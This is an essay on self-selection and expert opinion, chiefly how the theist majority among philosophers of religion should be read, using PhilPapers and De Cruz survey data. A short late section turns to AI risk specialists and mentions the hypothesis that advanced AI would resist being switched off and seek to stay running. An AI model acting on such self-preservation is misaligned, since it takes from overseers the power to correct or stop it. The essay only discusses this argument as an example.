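# Self-selection among specialists: what philosophers' surveys suggest about trusting AI risk experts

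## Specialists, experts and self-selection

Self-selection happens when people enter or leave a field partly because of views they already hold. It makes a profession's majority opinion hard to interpret, because a survey can give the same result whether members reached their view by studying the question or took up the subject because they already held that view. The best-known case comes from philosophy. The online essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* quotes two results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers sent to academic philosophers. About 67% of respondents accepted or leaned toward atheism. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, the branch that examines arguments for and against God's existence, 69.5% accepted or leaned toward theism.

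A specialist is someone who works professionally on a question, whether or not they judge it more reliably than other people do. An expert is someone whose knowledge or skills make their judgement on a question more reliable than an outsider's. Philosophers of religion are clearly specialists on the existence of God, but whether they are also experts on it is disputed.

### The argument from specialist opinion

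The first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, had already turned up the same pattern. Feser (2009), in *Trust the experts*, a blog post by a philosopher who defends traditional arguments for God's existence, drew the conclusion that suited theism. The people who have studied those arguments in depth understand them best, and they mostly believe, so other philosophers hold their atheism with more confidence than they are entitled to. The reasoning works for any claim P:

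1. Specialists on a question know the arguments and evidence about it better than other people do.
2. Knowing the arguments and evidence makes a person's judgement on the question more reliable.
3. Most specialists on the question accept P.
4. So P is probably true.

People routinely treat the beliefs of doctors and structural engineers as evidence, and there is nothing odd about doing so. In *Religious Disagreement*, De Cruz imagines Dan, who knows that Kabita is thoughtful and learns that she is a Buddhist. Dan can reasonably wonder whether he has missed something about Buddhism. Kabita cannot reason the same way about herself ("I am thoughtful and I believe it, so there must be something in it"), but her belief gives an outsider some information.

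Premise 1 is fairly safe in the case of God, since a leading philosopher of language may never have spent a month on the arguments. Premise 3 is a matter of counting. Self-selection is a reason to doubt premise 2. Knowing the arguments improves a person's judgement only if the judgement responds to them. Someone who believed P before studying the arguments, and would have gone on believing it however they turned out, knows more than an outsider but is no better a guide to P. Mizrahi, a philosopher who has written on appeals to expert opinion, holds that an expert's judgement is evidence for a claim only if experts are significantly more likely than novices to be right. Specialists in a field where premise 2 fails do not meet this requirement, so they are not experts in the relevant sense.

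Feser predicted that some atheists would take the figures to show only that many people who believe in God for non-philosophical reasons had entered the subject, and they did. *Quick Links* (exapologist, 2012) reports that when the argument resumed on philosophy blogs that year, bloggers discussed whether dissenting specialists should lose confidence and whether non-experts should defer to the majority. The main reply was again self-selection, along with motivated reasoning and confirmation bias, the habit of weighing evidence in favour of what one already thinks.

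The reply can also be applied to the profession as a whole. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that students encounter philosophy as a subject hostile to religion, so atheists and agnostics continue with it while committed believers move to other subjects. The essay offers no data for this conjecture about undergraduates. But the conjecture about philosophers of religion is of the same kind, and anyone who uses self-selection to explain away the theist majority among them has to consider whether it also explains some of the atheist majority in the profession.

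### How an outsider can recognise an expert

An outsider who doubts premise 2 needs a way to pick out the experts among the specialists. In *Experts*, the standard treatment of this problem, Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice can reasonably trust one of two disagreeing authorities more than the other while remaining a novice.

Goldman distinguishes a reputational expert, who is widely believed to be an expert, from an objective expert, who has many more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than the vast majority of people and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. Knowing slightly more than an ignorant public is not enough. He also distinguishes a field's primary questions (does God exist?) from its secondary questions (what are the arguments, and how have prominent people answered them?). Someone with extensive knowledge of only the secondary questions is an expert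 in a weak sense, while the strong sense also requires getting the primary questions largely right. Premise 1 of the argument from specialist opinion establishes only weak expertise. A theist and an atheist who have each spent forty years on the problem of evil both know the literature thoroughly, but at most one of them is right about whether God exists.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, one of which is the arguments the two sides present. Most of an expert's premises are esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check them. But the novice can notice that one side answers every objection while the other never does, and can take this as a sign of superior knowledge. Goldman calls the sign indirect and delicate, since a trained debater can give the same impression.

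A novice can also ask how many other experts agree with each side, and what people qualified to appraise the two rivals think of them. Credentials are one form of such appraisal. A doctorate shows that examiners found a candidate competent in the methods and accepted facts of a discipline. Where the discipline has no accepted answer, as on whether God exists, a doctorate mostly shows command of the arguments, which is again weak expertise.

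Interests and biases also affect how much trust an expert deserves. An expert witness whose living depends on testifying for the defence deserves less trust than a rival with nothing at stake. Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole discipline, because a novice who asks other members for corroboration will be consulting people with the same bias. A discipline can become biased in this way when people enter it because of what they already believe.

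Goldman thinks a novice's best evidence of expertise may be a track record. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only someone with special knowledge can assess it today, but anyone there will be able to check it on the day. If a forecaster keeps getting such things right, the novice can verify that the forecaster has an ability the novice lacks, without acquiring that ability. Claims about the existence of God can't be checked this way, so the test that would best separate experts from mere specialists is missing in the case that gave rise to the puzzle.

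That leaves a good deal resting on numbers, and here Goldman's analysis is at its most exact. He uses Bayes' rule, on which an observation should move a person according to its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 is no evidence. Suppose a specialist X believes some hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio of that fact is

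P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false).

Now a second specialist, Y, turns out to believe H too. To get the ratio for both facts together, one multiplies the first ratio by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

If Y blindly follows a guru X, Y is certain to agree with X whether H is true or false. The second ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true of a less strict follower who agrees with X 80% of the time in either case. If X is twice as likely to believe H when it is true (0.6) as when it is false (0.3), the combined ratio is 0.48 ÷ 0.24, which is still 2. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y agrees 80% of the time when H is true and 40% when it is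 false, the combined ratio rises to 0.48 ÷ 0.12, or 4. Y can meet this condition by investigating separately, or by examining X's reasons critically and being ready to reject them.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. He argues that the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and rumour examples are unpersuasive. Even on Goldman's own terms, followers can matter in at least one way. People choose their gurus, and if they choose with some skill, the size of a following is evidence of how reliable the guru is. A novice who already knows the guru's reliability learns nothing more about it from the size of the following, but few novices know it.

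The guru can also be something other than a person, such as a religious upbringing. A philosopher who would have kept her childhood faith whatever the arguments looked like is a non-discriminating reflector of her parents, and the testimony of a hundred colleagues with the same history adds very little to hers.

### How a field comes to agree

When the 2009 survey results came out, David Chalmers offered three explanations for gaps between specialists and other philosophers, which are quoted in *Specialist Views in General Philosophy of Science* (2009), a blog post on one such gap. Specialists may have better grounds for their judgements, people with certain views may be more likely to enter the speciality, or an "insider literature" may corrupt specialists' judgement. A commenter on the post argued that small gaps could well come from better judgement, but that a large gap makes the other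 causes likelier, because philosophers are rarely that badly informed about each other's subjects. He also noted that specialists may understand a term such as "realism" differently from outsiders, in which case a survey would show a gap even though the two groups don't disagree.

Chalmers's three headings cover several distinct processes. Many of the examples below come from *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (2018), for which De Cruz asked philosophers of religion how they came to their subject and whether their beliefs had changed.

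- Entering because one already believes. A retired British professor told De Cruz that he had been a Christian and thought philosophy could supply much-needed arguments for God's existence and for Christian doctrine, which he would publish.
- Entering because one finds the question important. This need not involve any wish to defend a view, but it tilts a field whenever believers care about the question more than non-believers do. Peter Smith, replying to a reader at AskPhilosophers (2010), a site where philosophers answer the public, remarked that his non-believing colleagues mostly showed no interest at all in the philosophy of religion. De Cruz's comparison is with sport: people who like it are likelier to find the philosophy of sport worth their time.
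- Entering because the evidence persuaded one. A programmer with no opinion about AI reads an argument that advanced systems would resist being switched off, finds it convincing, and changes jobs to work on the problem.
- Learning after entry. A learning effect is a change of view caused by studying a field's arguments and evidence. One American assistant professor in De Cruz's study began the philosophy of religion as an atheist, worked through many arguments on both sides, found his first impression of them too simple, and came to lean toward belief in God.
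- Leaving after losing the belief. Another respondent lost her faith during an introductory philosophy course and stayed in the subject, partly to understand what had happened to her. Someone who lost interest along with the faith and moved to logic would simply vanish from the count of specialists, and the theist share would go up.
- Hiring and funding. In De Cruz's sample 30% of respondents worked at faith-based institutions, though several said that the affiliation was mostly nominal. Money can do the same work elsewhere. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug companies behind them. (The gap alone cannot show whether sponsors bent the conclusions or chose to sponsor the studies that they expected to go well.)
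- Influence of colleagues. De Cruz repeats an observation by the philosopher G. A. Cohen about a dispute over whether some statements are true by meaning alone. Most Oxford graduate students of his generation thought that some are, and most at Harvard tended to think otherwise. Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols, in *Diagnosing bias in philosophy of religion*, find a sign of partisanship in what theists almost never write. A theist could consistently grant that horrendous evil is strong evidence against God and argue that stronger evidence outweighs it. Hardly any do.
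- Who answers the survey. Here the field itself may not agree at all. A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to a confident use of a survey of AI researchers to which only about 17% had replied, and compared it to quoting philosophers of religion as if they spoke for all philosophers.

Several of these effects usually operate at once, even within a single career. The American professor's change of mind is a learning effect, but something drew him to the subject while he was still an atheist, and something kept him there afterwards.

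### Persuasion and prior belief

Surveys can give identical results for a field whose members were persuaded by the evidence and a field whose members already believed. If the evidence had been weaker, fewer programmers would have found the argument about AI convincing, and fewer would have changed jobs. But the child of devout parents would still have grown up believing in God, and would have been just as likely to take up the philosophy of religion. Upbringing is the usual example of what De Cruz, following the philosopher Katia Vavova, calls an irrelevant influence: a cause of a belief that has no bearing on whether the belief is true. A majority that comes from such causes mostly reflects how common the belief was among the people who might have joined the field.

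Selection is also a problem when specialists were persuaded before they entered the field, because the readers who were not persuaded went into other work. Suppose 1,000 outsiders read an argument and 900 accept it, while another 1,000 read a different argument and 50 accept it. If only the convinced take up each subject, both fields will be unanimous. The informative number is the share of readers each argument convinced, which a survey of specialists does not measure.

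The testimony of prior believers still has some value. Someone who enters the field with a faith, spends decades on the best objections to it and keeps it has at least found that they can go on believing despite those objections. One sceptical commenter under Feser's post conceded that this was significant, but added that people who came to the subject because of their religion are the last people one would expect to give it up. How far an outsider should discount a majority of this kind depends on how often such people change their minds.

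### The same puzzle about AI

Existential risk from AI is the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. Hardly anyone would join the small profession that works on it without already thinking the danger large enough to deserve a career. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett of people who work in AI safety and governance. On average they were more worried than the respondents to earlier surveys of AI researchers in general. This could be because they know more about the danger, or because worried people are more likely to enter the field. Selection can favour optimists too. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looked at an older collection of predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual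 tasks. Those working on AGI typically expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. The page treats selection as a likely cause but says that expertise is hard to rule out. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would mostly seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Respondents who worried least also knew least about ideas of this sort. Learning the ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

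## How specialists' answers differ from other philosophers'

Most of the evidence on how philosophers of religion differ from their colleagues comes from the 2009 and 2020 surveys by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. Respondents gave their areas of specialisation as well as their views, so the results also allow comparisons between specialists and other philosophers on questions where few people would suspect the specialists of defending a faith.

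### Who answered

In *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2013) describe the first survey. They invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, and 931 (47.2%) completed it. Eighty-nine of the departments granted doctorates, were in English-speaking countries and scored at least 1.9 in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of philosophy programmes. The other ten, most of them in continental Europe, had comparable strength in analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities. Other philosophers, students and members of the public could also take the survey, but the analysis concentrates on the invited group.

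Respondents answered thirty questions, such as "God: theism or atheism?", and could accept an answer or lean toward it. The headline percentages combine the two. People who didn't want to pick a side had about ten other options, including accepting both answers or neither, calling the question too unclear, being undecided, or saying they didn't know the issue well enough. The published results group all of these under "other". Bourget and Chalmers didn't define the labels, partly because they thought longer descriptions would introduce new ambiguities.

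They also asked philosophers to guess the results. The 216 members of the invited group who guessed were wrong by about 15 percentage points on average. For instance, they expected two-thirds of their colleagues who took a side to call aesthetic value subjective, but only 46% did. So a novice who wants to count how many experts hold each view, as Goldman suggested, should not rely on a single philosopher's impression of what the others think.

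*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, summarises the answers of 1,785 philosophers to 100 questions. They invited 7,685 people, a wider group than in 2009, of whom 6,112 were in philosophy departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, and 1,573 were elsewhere and publish in English. Only 23% completed the survey. The wider group doesn't fully explain the fall from the 2009 rate, since the rate was just 27% in departments like those surveyed in 2009. Everyone received 40 main questions and a random ten of the remaining 60, and could then volunteer to answer more.

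The 2020 survey covered a wider population than the 2009 survey, and this changed the answers. Of all respondents, 18.9% were theists, but only 12.5% were in departments comparable to those of 2009. So a rise in theism between the two surveys' overall results would not mean that philosophers were becoming more religious.

### Calculating a specialist effect

Respondents chose their own specialities from a list of more than thirty areas. In 2009 they could name up to six, so someone could count as a philosopher of religion even if that was the least of their six interests. To find a specialist effect, Bourget and Chalmers linked each question to at least one relevant area and compared the people who had named that area with everyone else. They left out the "other" answers and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%.

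The reason for leaving them out is clearest with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about whether to take one box or two. In 2009, 23.5% of respondents said they weren't familiar enough with it to answer. Counting them in the total would make both answers look less popular outside decision theory than inside it, even if specialists and non-specialists who knew the puzzle were split the same way.

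In 2009 the average gap between specialists and others was 9.3 points. Bourget and Chalmers concluded that "there is such a thing as specialist opinion in philosophy", and left open whether specialists are more likely to be right. For the 2020 survey they added a chi-squared significance test, which compares the number of specialists who gave each answer with the number expected if specialism made no difference. They published a gap only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

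Some of the 2020 results are below. The percentages leave out "other" answers, and a person who endorsed two answers to a question counts toward both.

| Speciality | Answer | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of religion | Theism: God exists | 77.8% | 17.0% |
| Philosophy of religion | Design explains fine-tuning, the fact that the constants of physics fall within the narrow range that allows life | 73.7% | 12.5% |
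| Metaphysics | Heavyweight realism: disputes about what exists have substantive, objective answers | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| Philosophy of gender, race and sexuality | Race is a social category | 96.2% | 71.5% |
| Decision theory | One-boxing in Newcomb's problem | 22.7% | 46.1% |
| Aesthetics | Aesthetic value is objective | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Logic | Classical logic is the right logic | 54.3% | 73.2% |
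| Philosophy of science | Scientific realism: successful theories are roughly true, even about things nobody can observe | 76.5% | 84.3% |

The full table for 2020 has 88 entries, and most of the gaps between specialists and other philosophers are smaller than 20 points. Only three are larger than 30, and all three belong to philosophers of religion. Two of those concern fine-tuning and are closely related to the theism gap, because people who believe in God are much more likely to think that God set the physical constants. The theism figures alone would therefore exaggerate how much specialists usually differ from their colleagues.

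Several of the gaps were about the same size in both surveys. In 2009, 74% of aestheticians who took a side said aesthetic value is objective, against 54% of others, and the 2020 figures are almost identical. Metaphysicians were more likely both times to accept Platonism, the view that abstract objects such as numbers exist (62% against 47% in 2009, 64% against 43% in 2020). Among philosophers of religion, 79% accepted theism in 2009, against 13% of others. Random noise is unlikely to produce such similar gaps in two surveys, although some of the same people answered both.

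### Specialists who doubt the standard view

Specialists are sometimes less likely than other philosophers to accept what their subject traditionally teaches. One example is classical logic, the system in introductory textbooks, on which every statement is either true or false and no contradiction is true. Almost three-quarters of philosophers who aren't logicians and who took a side accept it, but only a little over half of logicians do.

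Philosophers of science are likewise less likely than their colleagues to accept scientific realism, though the gap is under eight percentage points and a clear majority of them are realists. Among specialists in metaphilosophy, the study of philosophy itself, 12.2% think there is no philosophical knowledge, compared with 3.5% of other philosophers.

These cases count against the simple suspicion that people specialise in order to defend the orthodox position, but they do not rule out self-selection. A student who finds classical logic unsatisfying has a good reason to become a logician, while one who has never thought about it has a good reason to work on something else and choose "classical" on a survey. Learning would produce the same pattern, since logicians spend years studying rival systems that most philosophers barely know.

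### Which specialists to count

The argument from specialist opinion relies on the premise that most specialists accept a claim. Whether that premise is true depends on who counts as a specialist on the question, and different choices can give opposite answers.

The principle of sufficient reason holds that there is an explanation for everything. In 2020, 60.5% of specialists in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century philosophy accepted it, compared with 41.9% of other philosophers. Its most famous defenders, Leibniz and Spinoza, wrote in that period. Metaphysicians, who study the question directly, were less likely than other philosophers to accept it (36.3% compared with 47.2%). An outsider who wanted to defer to the specialists would first have to choose between the historians and the metaphysicians.

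The same thing happened between the two surveys with laws of nature. Followers of David Hume hold that a law is only a regular pattern in what happens, with nothing that makes the pattern hold. The 2009 analysis treated philosophers of science as the specialists, and they were more Humean than others (46% against 28%). In 2020, the only specialists with a listed effect on this question were metaphysicians, who were less Humean than others (26% against 40%). The two surveys picked out different people as specialists, so probably neither group changed its mind very much.

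Specialists also tend to dislike the choices on offer. Across all the questions in 2009, they rejected the alternatives 15.4% of the time, for example by accepting an intermediate view or calling the question unclear. Non-specialists did so 12.2% of the time. Among specialists the rate was 38.8% for the question whether knowledge comes mainly from experience or from reason, and 36.9% for whether aesthetic value is objective or subjective. So three-quarters of aestheticians may have sided with objectivity, but only after more than a third of aestheticians had declined to choose in those terms. (The three-quarters is the 2020 figure, but the 2009 one is nearly the same.)

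### Two figures for theism

The "other" answers also explain why there are two figures for theism among philosophers of religion. Of the 101 in the 2020 survey, 70 accepted or leaned toward theism, 20 accepted or leaned toward atheism, and 11 gave some other answer, including 5 who were agnostic or undecided. The first group is 69.3% of all 101, almost exactly the 69.5% that *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* quotes. If the 11 are excluded, it is 77.8%.

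Excluding "other" answers made a similar difference in 2009. The blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) reported 72.3% theism, 19.1% atheism and 8.5% other. Without the "other" answers, the theist share rises to about 79%.

Both figures are correct. The larger one is the share of theists among philosophers of religion who take a side, and the smaller one is the share among all philosophers of religion. Rescaling is harmless for Newcomb's problem because it mostly removes people who don't know the subject. On the question of God, however, it removes agnostics, who may know the arguments well and find them inconclusive, so they belong in any estimate of whether studying the arguments leads to belief.

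### Small groups and significance

Some of the specialist groups are small. In 2009 there were 234 metaphysicians but only 47 philosophers of religion, 38 aestheticians and 31 decision theorists. Among decision theorists, 70% preferred two boxes, compared with 59% of other philosophers. In a group of 31, that 11-point gap amounts to three or four people. The gap was twice as large in 2020, which makes it less likely to be due to chance.

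This worry does not apply to the theism gap, which is 61 points. If the ninety philosophers of religion who took a side in 2020 were a random sample, the margin of error on their 77.8% would be roughly nine points either way.

The table lists only statistically significant differences, which are harder to detect in small groups. In a large group, even a trivial gap can be significant. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, appear because 82.9% of them accept that some knowledge doesn't depend on experience, against 79.0% of other philosophers. A speciality with thirty members would need a far bigger gap to appear. So a question's absence from the table is not evidence that specialists and other philosophers agree about it. Bourget and Chalmers tested every question at the 5% level, so a few of the smallest differences listed are probably due to chance.

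### Who did not reply

With a response rate of 23%, the people who replied could easily differ from those who didn't. For the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers knew only the names and universities of the philosophers who hadn't replied, so they estimated gender from first names. They found that men had replied more often than women (48% against 37.7%). Correcting for gender and region barely changed any answer.

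Bourget and Chalmers had better information in 2020, because a database of philosophers let them estimate people's specialities from their publications. Specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and related areas were about one and a half times as common among respondents as in the invited population. Historians of philosophy were under-represented, and specialists in areas such as Asian and continental philosophy appeared at half the expected rate. Bourget and Chalmers gave more weight to respondents from the under-represented groups. This raised the share of theists from 18.8% to 19.1% and lowered the share of atheists from 66.4% to 64.9%. Few answers moved by more than three points, and only two by more than five. The biggest change was a fall of more than nine points in the proportion who think that no contradiction can be true.

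A second bias affects the 60 additional questions, because the people who volunteered for extra ones were not typical. On the fine-tuning question, for example, 12.2% of everyone who received it chose design, compared with 9.2% of those who had it among their fifty compulsory questions.

These corrections apply to the profession as a whole. They can make up for a shortage of historians, but they can't show whether, within the philosophy of religion, believers were more likely to reply than atheists. Bourget and Chalmers accept that some biases they could not measure probably remain. If philosophers of religion were split evenly, theists would have had to be three and a half times as likely as atheists to respond to produce the reported split of 70% to 20%. If they were split like other philosophers, theists would have had to be about seventeen times as likely. Uneven response might have inflated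 the theist majority somewhat, but it could not account for the gap between these specialists and other philosophers.

### The direction of influence

None of this shows why specialists differ. Bourget and Chalmers see perhaps some case for giving specialists' opinions special weight where specializing shaped their views, rather than their views leading them to specialize. But they state that their data do not directly show which way the influence runs, or whether specialist opinion tracks the truth. The 2020 survey did not ask what respondents had believed before they chose their fields.

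Philosophers of religion differ from other philosophers on subjects outside their specialty. In 2020 the correlation between specialising in the philosophy of religion and believing in God was 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with thinking early abortion permissible was about as strong in the opposite direction, at −0.42. Philosophers of religion were also somewhat more favourable than others to capital punishment and capitalism. The arguments for God's existence don't bear on capitalism, so that difference fits the idea that many of these specialists already had a whole outlook when they entered the field. But someone converted by the arguments might have picked up the rest of the outlook later, from a church or colleagues.

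The other set comes from philosophers who were in the invited group in 2009 and answered again in 2020. Among them, theism went from 10.1% to 10.7% and atheism from 78.6% to 77.2%. On most questions the balance of answers shifted by less than two points, which Bourget and Chalmers take to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views. But the totals wouldn't show conversions that cancelled each other out. These philosophers also already had academic posts in 2009, so if studying philosophy as students changed their minds, it did so before the first survey.

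## Why most philosophers of religion are theists

Most philosophers of religion are theists largely because most of them were believers before they took up the subject. The best evidence comes from De Cruz, who asked philosophers of religion what had drawn them to the field and whether their religious beliefs had changed. Some atheists have used her figures to argue that studying the philosophy of religion tends to weaken belief, but they overlook how many of these philosophers were believers to begin with. Correcting this mistake does not give theists a good argument from expertise either.

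### De Cruz's survey

De Cruz recruited participants through Philos-L, an email list for philosophers, and two philosophy blogs. She accepted professional philosophers of religion from graduate students upward. Of the 150 who replied, she analysed the 139 who had answered all or nearly all of the questions. Almost half worked in the US and about a quarter in the UK, and 83% were men.

Participants answered nine questions in their own words and at any length. Two Oxford postgraduates, one studying philosophy and the other theology, sorted the answers into categories that De Cruz had drawn up. They didn't know the respondents' ages, genders or countries. They usually agreed, and discussed any disagreements.

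Of the 139, 85 (61%) were theists, 25 were atheists and 8 were agnostics. The other 21 fitted none of these groups. Some were pantheists or polytheists, some had conflicting beliefs, and a few named no affiliation. All but five of the theists were Christians.

The survey has no response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. One of the blogs, Prosblogion, specialises in the philosophy of religion and may attract a larger share of believers than the field as a whole. But De Cruz lists three other surveys, in which between 60% and 73% of philosophers of religion were theists, so her figure is not unusual.

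### Why they chose the subject

Respondents could give more than one reason for specialising. Fifty of them (36%) mentioned their religious identity or a religious experience, 46 (33%) mentioned an interest in the philosophical questions, and 28 (20%) mentioned something in their education, such as an inspiring teacher. Twenty were curious about religion as a cultural or historical phenomenon, and 15 mentioned their upbringing. One atheist graduate student chose the field because she thought the work in it was weaker than in metaphysics, which left more obvious things to say.

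Altogether, 44% cited religious identity, upbringing or both as reasons. A few of them were atheists who had lost a childhood faith, but someone from a secular family would usually have neither reason.

Only ten people (7%) said they wanted to defend or spread their faith, and all ten were Christians. De Cruz concludes that the philosophy of religion is not mainly apologetics, the defence of a religion by argument. The true number is probably higher, because she expects philosophers to play down motives that don't suit their image as impartial reasoners. But believers who join only to understand their own faith better still add to the theist majority.

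De Cruz also asked how people's religious beliefs, or lack of them, related to their work. Twenty respondents (14%) put religion first. One of them, an assistant professor at a Christian college in the US, wrote that if philosophy contradicted the plain reading of Scripture he would "redo my sums". Nine people (6.5%) put philosophy first. A third of the sample described a close relationship between the two without ranking them, and 16 people saw little or no connection.

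The twenty who put religion first say they would not let an argument overturn their faith, so their belief is little evidence of how good the arguments are.

### More left than joined

Seventeen of the 139 (12%) had gone from religious belief to atheism or agnosticism, and 13 (9%) had gone the other way. Five had moved from one religious view to another. Twenty-three reported having better grounds for what they already believed, 22 had become less dogmatic, and 25 had changed little or not at all. Another 33 fitted no category. One professor had gone from agnosticism to atheism and back, briefly believed in God about ten years into his career, and then settled on atheism.

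An earlier report of De Cruz's data used slightly different categories. Of the 136 people who answered the question about belief change, 11.8% had moved toward atheism or agnosticism and 8.1% toward theism. In a post on the blog Crucial Considerations, Adriano Mannino used these figures to choose between two explanations of the theist majority, "expert knowledge" and "selection bias". Skeptic Ink's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8* reprints much of his argument. Debunking Christianity (2015), a blog whose author wants the philosophy of religion to end as a subject, also publicised it.

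Mannino reasoned that if the arguments for God were convincing, people should move toward theism as they became experts, but more had moved away from it than toward it. He inferred that the share of theists among these philosophers must have been even higher before they studied the subject, and that selection explains why most of them are theists. He added that 33.7% of theists said philosophy had tempered their beliefs, compared with 10.3% of atheists. He accepted that those who became theists might have responded to strong arguments and those who left theism to weak ones, but thought this very implausible. He concluded that the theist majority should not worry atheists.

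Most of these philosophers began as believers, so more people could lose their belief than gain one. That more left than joined therefore doesn't show that studying the subject favours atheism. Suppose a field starts with 75 believers and 25 nonbelievers, and everyone has the same 20% chance of changing sides for no good reason. On average, fifteen people will lose their belief and five will gain one. The field will then have 65 believers and 35 nonbelievers, although nothing in it favours atheism.

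The useful comparison is between the share of believers who gave up their belief and the share of nonbelievers who became believers. De Cruz doesn't calculate these conversion rates, but her counts are enough to work them out. Of her 118 theists, atheists and agnostics, 23 had changed sides. The calculation assumes that the other 95 started out with their current views.

| | Began as believers | Began as nonbelievers |
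|---|---|---|
| Theists now | 74 | 11 |
| Atheists or agnostics now | 12 | 21 |
| Total | 86 | 32 |
| Changed sides | 14% | 34% |

The nonbelievers were more than twice as likely as the believers to change their minds. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one to three times in a hundred. The share of theists hardly moved, from 73% (86 of 118) to 72% (85 of 118). If everyone had been equally likely to change, about 17 believers would have stopped believing and 6 nonbelievers would have started, reducing the share to 64%.

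De Cruz's 2018 paper instead compares how many in each group had changed their views. About a third of the atheists and agnostics were former believers (12 of 33, which is 36%, though she gives 33%), while only 13% of the theists were former nonbelievers (11 of 85). The difference is statistically significant, but it shows what members of each group used to believe, not how likely anyone was to change. De Cruz doesn't claim that it favours atheism. She explains it by the subject attracting people who find religion important, who are more likely to have had a religious upbringing.

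### Why the rates do not vindicate theism

There are several reasons not to conclude that the arguments for God are better than those against, even if nonbelievers who study the philosophy of religion are twice as likely to change their minds as believers are. Theists could turn Mannino's argument around to suggest that they are.

Many of the changes came too early to show what happens to people who go on to specialise. De Cruz asked whether people's beliefs had changed over time, "especially" since they became philosophers, but the people who lost their faith often did so as undergraduates. One man began to give up his belief in his second year, while reading Hume's *Dialogues*, a classic critique of arguments for God. Changes like his show what a first encounter with philosophy can do.

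Some philosophers of religion may also have entered the field because they converted. Imagine 100 atheist students who take a course on arguments for God. Ten of them come to believe, and five of those ten are so struck by the experience that they specialise in the subject. Of the 90 who remain atheists, only ten specialise. A survey of these 15 specialists would find that 33% had converted, although only 10% of the students did. Losing faith can also lead people to specialise. One woman lost hers in an introductory course and stayed in the philosophy of religion partly to understand why.

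De Cruz surveyed only current philosophers of religion, so the survey missed anyone who lost their faith and took up another subject. If 26 believers had done so, the conversion rate for believers would be 34% (38 of 112), the same as for nonbelievers. The survey also missed nonbelievers who got bored and moved to another field without changing their minds, and counting them would lower the nonbelievers' rate.

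The rates are based on only 23 people, some of whom may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to arguments. The 33 respondents with complicated histories could include further converts in either direction.

### The starting share and the effect of study

Even if conversions did respond to good arguments, they would have to be much more common before the majority in a field like this showed who was right. Call the share of believers at entry s₀ and the share after study s₁. Let a be the conversion rate of believers and b the conversion rate of nonbelievers. Then

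s₁ = s₀(1 − a) + (1 − s₀)b

The term s₀(1 − a) is the share of people who start as believers and keep their view, and (1 − s₀)b is the share who start as nonbelievers and adopt it. De Cruz's counts give 0.73 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.34 ≈ 0.72.

Now suppose that study works as it should, changing the minds of 10% of people who are wrong and 2% of people who are right. If the belief is true, a is 0.02 and b is 0.10. If it is false, the two values swap. These rates are invented, but they show how a modest learning effect would change a field that recruits mostly believers and one that recruits mostly nonbelievers.

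| Believers at entry | Believers after study, if the belief is true | Believers after study, if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 76% | 68% |
| 15% | 23% | 15% |

Whether the belief is true changes the share of specialists who accept it by eight percentage points in each field, and the field's starting point changes it by 53. More than two-thirds of the specialists in the first field will accept the belief even if it is false, and more than three-quarters of those in the second will not accept it even if it is true.

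Stronger or repeated learning would eventually end the false belief's majority. If study changed the minds of half of those who were wrong, a false belief that began at 75% would fall to 38%. With the weaker rates, the believers would lose their majority only after five rounds of study, each as effective as the one before. That is unlikely, because people who have read the main arguments and kept their view will probably be less open to them the next time.

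De Cruz's conversion rates shouldn't be applied to the rest of the profession, because the nonbelievers in her sample chose to work on religion, and some may have done so because they already felt drawn to belief. Philosophers who find the subject dull would probably be harder to convert. If 15% of all philosophers began as believers and everyone then studied the philosophy of religion, her rates would make 42% of them theists, but the real share would probably be lower.

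### How belief affects the rating of arguments

People can keep a belief through years of study because the arguments support it, or because they judge the arguments by whether they like the conclusion. De Cruz and Johan De Smedt looked for signs of the second in a survey of 802 people, 271 of them specialists in the philosophy of religion. Respondents rated arguments for and against God from "very weak" to "very strong". Theists rated the arguments for God higher than atheists did, and the arguments against God lower. First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012) quotes De Cruz's early comments on the results. She first thought they mainly showed confirmation bias, but after analysing the individual arguments more closely, she became convinced that specialising in the subject makes a difference too.

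The ratings alone don't prove that anyone was biased. A theist could have rated an argument highly because it was good, and be a theist for the same reason. Tobia adds in *Does Religious Belief Impact Philosophical Analysis?* that respondents saw only the names of the arguments, such as "the argument from beauty". A theist who knows the literature on one side may remember a better version of an argument than an atheist does, in which case they rated different versions.

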